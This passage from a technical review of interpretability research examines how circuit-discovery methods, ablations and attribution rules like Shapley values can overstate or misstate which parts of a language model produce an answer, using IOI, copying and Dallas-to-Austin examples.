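Pruning can also hide the effect of many weak contributions. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer, for a total of 10, and pruning keeps only five of them, which add 0.5. If pruning also makes the whole residual stream 20 times smaller, the normalisation step before the output scales the 0.5 back up to 10, so the five-node circuit seems sufficient. When the researcher fixed the normalisation at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. Fixing the normalisation improved the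 circuits' performance on new prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

Another researcher, responding to the replication, suspected that similar problems might affect the work on neurons but hadn't checked. One possible problem is cancellation among the ablated parts. Suppose 200 neurons together add 3 to the logit difference, another 10,000 add 0.001 each, and a further 10,000 subtract 0.001 each. The 200 neurons alone give the full result of 3, and ablating them leaves 0. Their faithfulness and completeness are therefore perfect, even though the other neurons' contributions add up to 20 if their signs are ignored. Ablating random subsets of the other neurons, or subsets chosen to cause the most damage, could reveal this cancellation.

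*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of pruned circuits. It reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This supports the case for training sparse models, which the replication did not dispute, since its criticism was of the pruning method.

### The task and the metric

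Influence may be unusually concentrated in agreement tasks. When Lu and colleagues used the same search in BERT to study whether a sentence was positive or negative, the path found for each word carried only about 1% of that word's positive influence. They suggest that information about sentiment is more diverse, but they also used a model with twice as many layers, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Keeping only these paths still gave 86% accuracy, compared with 92% for the full model. A small set of paths can be enough to produce the right answer even if it carries little of the total influence.

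Factual questions also involve more than a handful of neurons. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, then hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Those 23 formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" could change the model's top answer.

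Changing the activity of one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions. This shows that the neuron can control the answer, but not that it normally supplies most of the answer's score. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The choice of metric can change the apparent number of routes even when the task and units stay the same. Suppose one component adds 2 to the logit of "is", while 1,000 others each add 0.01 to the logits of both "is" and "are". The first component accounts for the entire logit difference between the two words, but only 2 of the 12 added to the logit of "is". Agreement studies use the difference, whereas Kervadec and colleagues compared probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They needed far more edges to reproduce more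 than the most likely token.

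## Is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour the only one?

The agreement circuits show that a small part of a network can be enough to produce an answer, but a different small part might also be enough. Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives by searching GPT-2 small repeatedly and penalising each new circuit for reusing edges from an earlier one.

### Two circuits for one task

They used DiscoGP, which, like Edge Pruning, trains a mask over all the edges at once. The pruned edges carry zero instead of a corrupted value, so the circuit has to work without any signal from the rest of the network. (Chen and colleagues call a circuit that can do this a sheaf.) Training minimises

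L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The four terms penalise wrong answers, a large number of edges, a remainder that can still do the task, and overlap with an earlier circuit R. The λ values set their relative weights. The overlap term is

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(l_e), a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the mask favours keeping edge e.

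On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, this produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmarks, covering grammar and Python code, overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies of 91% to 100%.

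A and B share twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes would, mostly in the early layers, although Chen and colleagues describe their 4.1% overlap as close to chance. Random sets drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. A and B overlap by 64% if we count components instead of edges, so they largely connect the same components in different ways.

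### Does the intact network use both?

Backup heads mostly take over after an ablation, but Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". If A and B were independent and each sufficient in the intact network, B should still do the task after A is removed. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but accuracy falls to 46%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%.

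The 96 shared edges might be a bottleneck that both circuits need. The other 30,000 edges might also interfere with B, which was trained to work while they carry zero. Either way, B's perfect score in isolation doesn't show that it can do the task inside the network once A is removed.

An effect spread over many edges would not explain the result either. Suppose 100 edges each add 0.1 to the logit difference, and a difference of 1.0 is enough to choose the right name. Any ten edges are then sufficient on their own, so there are about 17 trillion sufficient circuits of ten edges, all contributing at once. But removing any ten leaves 9.0, and the model still gets the answer right. In GPT-2 small, removing A breaks the task, as the completeness term encourages it to.

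A better test would leave the shared edges alone. Researchers could remove A's 1,062 unshared edges from the intact network, then B's 1,193, then both sets. If nothing else compensates, the results should distinguish four possibilities:

| How the intact network uses the unshared edges | Remove A's | Remove B's | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either set is enough | Works | Works | Fails |
| It needs both sets | Fails | Fails | Fails |
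| It relies on A's set | Fails | Works | Fails |
| It needs neither set | Works | Works | Works |

Removing all of A can't distinguish these cases, because it also removes the shared edges. Perfect accuracy in isolation is compatible with every row. A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can produce the measured behaviour under a particular ablation, but not how much it contributes when the rest of the network is running.

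### Twenty circuits and a three-edge core

Chen and colleagues repeated the search twenty times with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, but only 11 appeared in all twenty. The researchers conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

The number of edges common to all runs is a strict measure, however. If every search had a 90% chance of keeping each edge of a genuine 100-edge core, only about 12 of those edges would appear in all twenty circuits. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost never all share an edge, and together they would use about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the circuits the searches found. The searches therefore choose the same edges much more often than they would by chance.

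The 11 common edges alone had an accuracy of over 90%. An exhaustive search among them found that three were enough for 86.7%. They form a single path:

input → MLP 0 → value input of L10H7 → output

L10H7 is one of the negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score. Yet in isolation it chooses the right name on most prompts.

A likely explanation is that the ablation changes what the head does. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no signal, so the head can't distinguish positions and should attend to all of them equally. In the sample sentence, "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. A head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary", leaving "Mary" ahead. This would solve the task by counting names, whereas the name movers in the intact network attend to "Mary" and copy it. If so, the smallest circuit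 reproduces the model's answers by a method the model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the otherwise intact network:

| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They take the second row as evidence that no single edge is indispensable. It also shows that the intact network doesn't need the path, since removing one edge breaks it. The fall to 31% accuracy after a second removal must therefore involve other paths through these edges. That is well below chance, so the damaged network is systematically biased towards the wrong name.

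The three edges also matter to the other circuits. Removing them from the circuits found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. So the twenty circuits are not independent, although they differ in most of their edges.

### Why many circuits could exist

To explain their results, Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that a task generally has many faithful circuits with little overlap. They argue by counting possible circuits. If four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a score, the first and last together contribute as much as the middle two. As the number of edges grows, the number of possible circuits grows much faster than the number of distinguishable totals, so some circuits must have nearly the same effect.

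The proof makes three main assumptions:

- **Additivity.** Each edge adds its output to the residual stream, and there is no normalisation.
- **Local linearity.** On the prompts being studied, each edge makes a fixed contribution to the final scores, whichever other edges are present.
- **A safe margin.** The model's top answer leads every other by at least γ, and pruning changes no score by as much as γ/2, so the top answer stays the same.

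A circuit's effect is a list of D numbers, one for each score measured on each prompt. If each number falls into one of k bins, there are k^D possible results. If there are more circuits than possible results, at least two circuits must have the same result.

This guarantee holds only for a limited number of prompts. The proof counts one edge per attention head and MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and about 5.8 × 10^45 ways to choose 78 of them. With ten bins and one score per prompt, that many circuits guarantee that some two match on 45 prompts, but not that any two match on 46. The proof needs more circuits than this to guarantee a pair with little overlap.

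Two circuits can also match each other without matching the full model. The margin assumption rules this out by requiring every pruned version to stay close to the full model. The theorem therefore explains how several faithful circuits could arise, but experiments are needed to determine whether GPT-2 small has them.

### Checking every circuit in a small network

An exhaustive search avoids the risk that training a mask creates an alternative circuit instead of finding one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

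The network has only 18 connections, so many of these circuits must overlap. At most three could be entirely separate, because the output has only three incoming connections. The result therefore shows that perfect accuracy doesn't identify a unique circuit, but it doesn't show that the network contains 85 independent mechanisms.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. XOR can be computed in more than one way:

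- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

For each algorithm, the researchers matched its intermediate results to groups of neurons. They then replaced those neurons' values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. Across the two algorithms, 159 matches passed every test. This ambiguity about the algorithm is separate from the question of how many circuits reproduce the behaviour, because even interventions on the whole network didn't determine which algorithm it used.

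### Different edges, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different edges can reflect the same computation in larger models too. The researchers studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the original five again, and the model had to produce the target. There were five sets of prompts, including separate sets for rarer and more common words and one mixed set. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each set for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

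In the largest model, circuits from different sets overlapped by an average of 37%, almost as much as circuits from fresh samples of the same set (39%), so the low overlap doesn't by itself suggest separate mechanisms for rare and common words. The circuits also worked on each other's prompts, with an average accuracy of 88% on their own set and 86% on the others. But circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger.

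They also tested the edges that appeared in only one set's circuits. Alone, these edges produced no correct answers. Adding them to the edges common to all five sets raised the largest model's accuracy by 76 percentage points on the set where ACDC found them and by 73 points on the others. The gain on the other sets should have been much smaller if these edges carried out a computation specific to rare or common words.

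Looking only at the edges that every circuit shares can be misleading. In the largest model, edges common to all five sets recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four of the sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Each circuit was a slightly different selection from a largely shared group of edges. The twenty IOI circuits might also have a core of edges that most of them share, although the overlap penalty would make it harder to see.

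Removing any of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.44%, even though other circuits for the same task contained many different edges. This could be because the circuits share a group of edges they all need, so removing one circuit also disables the others.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLPs. In the six models that passed this check, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

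Another part of the evidence is weaker. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, or the reverse. The largest model then gave the source prompt's answer about 97% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same set. But they did this at layer 21 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer. Copying it would then transfer the answer however the model had computed it.

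*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* separates three reasons why searches might return different circuits: the search may be unstable, one mechanism may have several adequate subgraphs, or the model may contain several independent pathways. The results support the first two explanations but don't establish the third. Testing for independent pathways would require ablating several circuits in the same model, as in the comparison of A and B above.

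### How the method changes the circuit

Some differences between circuits come from arbitrary details of the search. ACDC tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbers have no meaning. When Chen and colleagues changed this order on the IOI task, the circuits changed. With corrupted values on the pruned edges, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run appeared in every run (29%). Changing only the type of ablation, by setting those values to zero, reduced this to 302 of 6,951 edges (4%) and lowered average accuracy from 91% to 88%.

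The overlap between circuits also depends on what they are trained to reproduce. Edge Pruning normally trains a circuit to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With this objective, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 34%. When Chen and colleagues trained circuits only to give the correct answer, the minimum fell to 6.4%, while average accuracy rose from 97% to 99%. They suggest that matching the whole vocabulary retains edges that have little to do with the task. But choosing between two names is also an easy task, and many circuits can make the same choice while differing in all their other predictions.

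A circuit's accuracy depends partly on the ablation used to test it, so a circuit that works under one ablation may fail under another. The copying circuits kept most of the model's accuracy when the pruned edges carried corrupted values, but accuracy fell to near chance in the three largest models when those edges carried zeros. DiscoGP's circuits work with zeros because DiscoGP trains them with zeros on the pruned edges.

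Evaluators can also keep more of the network than the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge from any component that has a selected edge. For the edges common to all five sets of prompts, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Most of the largest model's apparent success on the looser test therefore came from edges outside the circuit being tested.

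The sample of prompts adds further variation. In later work on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. For scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then searched for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts with replacement so that some appeared more than once and others were left out. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.

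| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 56% | 44% |
| Newly generated prompts | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% | 15% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks. The errors also make the overlaps harder to interpret. If a circuit's output differs from the model's on 44% of prompts, finding a different circuit in a second search may only mean that neither search worked well.

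The same problem affects the comparison of seven search settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On indirect object identification (IOI), some circuits overlapped with the median circuit by as little as 7%, but they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so they are weak evidence that different circuits can reproduce the behaviour. The year-completion results are better evidence. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 overlapped by only 9% but had similar errors, 20% and 19%.

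When Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token vectors, the selected circuit also changed with the amount of noise. Circuits for completing a year in GPT-2 small were least consistent at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

Strict tests of sufficiency and necessity can reject a poor circuit, but a circuit that passes them may not be the only one that would. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues as evidence that many published circuits fail such tests.

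### Averaging over different kinds of prompt

A single circuit for a task can also combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Suppose component P has an effect of 0.2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while component Q has the reverse. Each has an average effect of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would remove both, even though every prompt depends on one of them. A lower threshold would keep both, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they work together, although they never affect the same prompt. Similarly, a circuit can have a high average faithfulness score and still fail on a group of prompts.

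This may happen even in the IOI task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families, and different sentence templates systematically produced different circuits.

Chen and colleagues separated two types of IOI sentence. The answer is the first name in ABBA sentences, such as "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and the second in BABA sentences, such as "John and Mary … John gave a drink to". No search on the mixed task had found an accurate circuit without the three core edges, but searches on each type separately found such circuits, using less than 3.5% of the model's edges. The researchers conclude that the core seems indispensable only when the two types are treated as one task.

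But separating the types also makes the task easier. A circuit for ABBA sentences can succeed by always choosing the first name, and one for BABA sentences by always choosing the second, without checking which name occurs twice. Testing each circuit on the other type would reveal this shortcut, because a circuit that relies on the order of the names would get almost every answer wrong, while one that detects the repeated name should still do well.

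## How should an output be credited to a chain of components?

A model can reach its answer by more than one route, even on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They asked whether the model first works out that the state is Texas.

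### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

In their attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for saying the name of a capital, then raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to features for saying "Austin". In a review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report both kinds of route in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model.

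The graph describes a replacement model, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested the chain in the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activity to −2 times the normal value. The model normally gives "Austin" a 98% probability. Four of the five tests cut this to 6% or less, and the fifth left it at 91%. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the "say a capital" features made it produce words that aren't capitals.

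They then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, which they had found with a similar prompt.

| Features activated instead of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

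All five swaps produced the expected capital. Each percentage is the model's probability in one altered run, not a success rate over many prompts. The example was also chosen from the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The swaps are good evidence that the model's answer depends on a representation of the state, but they don't show how much of the score for "Austin" normally comes through it. Suppose the Texas chain adds 1 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 3, so the chain supplies a quarter of the score. If effects scale with activity, setting the Texas features to −2 times their normal value changes the chain's contribution to −2, and "Austin" falls from 4 to 1. Adding California features at double strength gives "Sacramento" a score of 2, which puts it ahead. If the swap instead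 removed the Texas features and added the California features at normal strength, "Austin" would still lead by 3 to 1.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests that direct recall matters more, relative to step-by-step reasoning, in weaker models and on harder questions, where that reasoning is less reliable.

### Four claims about a chain

Someone who says that the model reached "Austin" through Texas could be making any of four claims, each requiring a different measurement: that the chain transmits some of the effect, that it carries a particular share, that the model can't produce the answer without it, or that it is enough to produce the answer.

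Consider an invented chain of three components, A → B → C. The logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, so the total effect is 4.0. Suppose researchers use path patching and get these results:

| What carries clean values | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Everything | 3.0 |
| Nothing | −1.0 |
| Only the chain | 0.2 |
| Everything except the chain | 1.3 |
| Everything except the outputs of A, B and C | −0.1 |

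The first four rows are enough to test all four claims:

| Claim | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chain transmits some effect | Its path-specific effect, compared with those of similar random chains | 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2 |
| It carries a stated share | Its path-specific effect divided by the total effect | 1.2 / 4.0 = 30% |
| It is necessary | Corrupt only the chain | The right answer still wins, by 1.3, so no |
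| It is sufficient | Corrupt everything except the chain | The right answer wins, by 0.2, so yes |

This chain is sufficient for the right answer even though it carries less than a third of the effect. It isn't sufficient for the full logit difference, so sufficiency has to be defined for a particular behaviour. Whether the chain is necessary or sufficient also depends on how close the model is to changing its answer. If every logit difference in the example were 1.5 lower, the chain would be necessary and no longer sufficient, but its share would still be 30%.

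The last row of the first table shows what happens when researchers ablate all three components. The logit difference falls by 3.1, which is 78% of the total effect. It would be wrong to credit the chain with 78%, because the ablation also blocks every other path through A, B or C. To separate these paths, researchers can put the clean outputs of all three components into the corrupted run. Suppose this raises the logit difference by 2.7. The 3.1 then has three parts:

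- 1.2 comes from the chain alone.
- 1.5 comes from other paths through the same components, including their interactions with the chain.
- 0.4 appears only when the rest of the network is also clean.

The chain carries 30% of the total effect when every other path carries corrupted values. When the other paths are clean, corrupting the chain lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.3, a loss of 1.7, or 43% of the total effect. An accurate statement of the 30% figure would therefore include the condition that all other paths are corrupted.

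### Why contributions add up and ablations don't

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compares summed contributions with ablations on the same predictions. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, each of them one MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head. A component's direct contribution to the logit of token t is

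κ = a (c · d)

where a is the component's activity, c is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and d is the direction that raises t's logit relative to the average token. The direction includes the final normalisation, fixed at its value in that run. All these contributions are terms in a sum that the model has already computed, so they add up exactly to the components' net push towards the token.

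Direct contributions cover only the last step, from a component to the output. The contributions of longer paths also add up in the linearised attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

An ablation instead runs the model again with components removed, which changes what the remaining components compute. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions, the token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those contributions. Self-repair offset the rest of the expected drop. The multi-component theorem described earlier also shows that the effects of separate ablations need not add up to the effect of ablating the same components together.

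Oskin found that on 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing a group of components changed the answer, but removing a larger group restored it. For example, suppose P adds 3 to the logit difference, Q adds 2 and S adds 0.5, while R subtracts 3 but is active only when it receives a signal from Q. The total is 2.5. Removing P leaves −0.5, so the answer changes. Removing both P and Q also stops R, which leaves 0.5 and restores the original answer. Although Q directly adds 2, removing Q alone would raise the logit difference by 1, because R would stop too.

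Oskin also tested three of the four claims on confident predictions, though for sets of components instead of chains. In a typical case, the top 53 contributors supplied 90% of the net push, and removing the top 13 changed the answer. A search found a set of 8 that could produce the answer with every other component at that position set to zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7%, so picking the top-ranked components rarely finds a set that works. The 8 components found by the search aren't enough to run the whole network, because the other positions in the text kept working normally.

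The figure of 53 depends on what it is a share of:

| Total used | Components needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute size of all contributions | 23,971 |

In this model, the push against the predicted token was typically about 20 times the net push, so the push towards it was about 21 times the net. The 53 components supply only about 4% of the push towards the token. Cancellation alone accounts for some of the apparent concentration. If half of the components pushed towards the token equally hard, about 990 of them would reach 90% of the net. The real contributions are much more concentrated than that, but comparing 53 with the total of 46,080 components exaggerates the concentration.

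Oskin argues that the contributions opposing the answer mostly maintain the residual stream in general and aren't evidence against that answer. The balance of positive and negative contributions was about the same for tokens that were nearly chosen as for weaker candidates. About three quarters of the total contribution in each direction came from the components' average activity, which doesn't depend on the position in the text. This is a good reason to list the cancelling contributions separately, but readers still need to know how large they are.

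### Dividing up the interactions

To divide an ablation effect among components, researchers have to decide how to split the interactions between them. One option is a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a network, the Shapley value averages a component's effect over every order in which the components could switch from corrupted to clean. The average over 24 orders in the earlier example with four paths was a Shapley value.

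For component i out of n, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of components that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output of a clean run in which the components outside S take their corrupted values. The shares add up to the loss from corrupting all n components together. Components with interchangeable effects get equal shares, and a component that never changes the output gets a share of zero.

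Shares with these properties can hide how the network works. Both inputs to an OR gate get 0.5, and so do both inputs to an AND gate, so the shares don't show whether one input is enough or both are required. When four components in a row each carry the whole effect, each gets only a quarter of the credit.

The shares also depend on how researchers divide the network into units. Suppose one of the OR gate's two inputs, M, consists of two neurons, either of which can do M's job. If researchers count the neurons separately, the gate has three interchangeable inputs, each with a third of the credit. M's combined share rises from a half to two thirds, although the network hasn't changed.

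Other methods divide the interactions differently. The table compares the methods for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, ignoring for simplicity that heads feed into one another.

| Method | Where an interaction goes | Runs per prompt pair | Do the shares add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt each head alone (NIE) | In full to every head involved | 145 | No |
| Restore each head alone (PIE) | To none of them | 145 | No |
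| Restore heads in one fixed order | To the last head restored | 145 | Yes |
| Shapley value | Equally to the heads involved | 2.2 × 10⁴³ | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | According to the gradients between the two inputs | One forward and one backward per step | Yes, with enough steps |

Integrated gradients sometimes agree with the Shapley value. In the earlier example Y = (M + B)², both methods give M a share of 3 and B a share of 6. For Y = M × B², with both inputs rising from 0 to 1, the Shapley value gives each input half because the output is zero if either input is zero. Integrated gradients give M a third and B two thirds because the output is more sensitive to B.

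Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. A thousand orders for 144 heads would take about 144,000 runs for each pair of prompts, and halving the sampling error would take four times as many.

For a claim about one chain, treating the chain as one unit and everything else as another takes much less computation. In the invented example, this requires only the first four runs in the table of logit differences. The chain's Shapley value is then the average of 1.2 and 1.7, which is 1.45, or 36% of the total effect. But the two original figures are more informative than their average, because the gap between them shows that the chain interacts with the rest of the network.

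### What to report

A sound report gives enough figures for a reader to see which claim the evidence supports. For the invented chain, it could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The corrupted prompt, quoted in full |
| Units | Attention heads and MLP layers |
| Total effect | 4.0 |
| Chain's effect with other paths corrupted | 1.2 (30%) |
| Chain's effect with other paths clean | 1.7 (43%) |
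| Remainder not credited to the chain | 2.8 or 2.3, respectively |
| Gross contributions of all paths | +7.0 and −3.0 |
| Restoring A, B and C together | Gain of 2.7 |
| Ablating A, B and C together | Loss of 3.1 |
| Ablating three random components from the same layers | Loss of 0.1 |

The gross contributions have to come from a method whose path contributions sum to the total effect. If such a method also gave the chain 1.2, the chain would supply 17% of the positive contributions. For an attribution graph, the remainder should include the contributions that pruning removed and those from error nodes.

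The random ablation shows whether removing any three components would do about as much damage as removing these three. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) uses this kind of control to study attention heads that handle the middle step of a two-step question, such as Texas in the Dallas example. Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages raised the loss on two-step questions by 0.84 to 2.07, depending on the model. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053. The group clearly matters, but the ablation doesn't measure what share of the answer's score passes through the middle step.

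### When a short chain is enough

How much credit a chain gets depends on which effect is being explained. Suppose we ask why the model says "Austin" instead of "Sacramento", and use the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas as the baseline. Both prompts ask for a capital, so the features for saying a capital should be about equally active and contribute little to the difference between the two answers. The Texas chain could then account for most of that difference, even if it supplies only a small part of the score for "Austin". If the baseline asked for the state's largest city instead, the capital features would matter much more.

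Some researchers judge explanations mainly by whether they help people predict and control a model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare interpretability to biology, where explanations at different levels of detail suit different purposes, such as predicting how a disease will progress or designing a medicine. By this standard, the Texas chain is a useful explanation because it lets researchers correctly predict what happens when they substitute another state. For that purpose alone, knowing the chain's exact share of the output would add little.

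This standard still requires tests, because a plausible label may not predict what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that seem to represent green and are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other leaves it unchanged. The second feature is connected to features for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer to a question about the code for green.

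The same preliminary work asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that affected the answer from ten groups of similar candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 when it saw the text that activated each feature and the tokens the feature promoted. Adding each feature's connections to later features improved the score to 0.355, which is still poor.

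A chain found on one prompt may also fail to predict the model's behaviour on another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts, not general algorithms. If someone edited the Texas chain so that the model placed Dallas in another state, the shortcut might still produce "Austin" when the question was worded differently. One sufficiently strong intervention may be enough to change one answer, but removing the model's reliance on the link between Dallas and Austin would require finding the weaker routes too.
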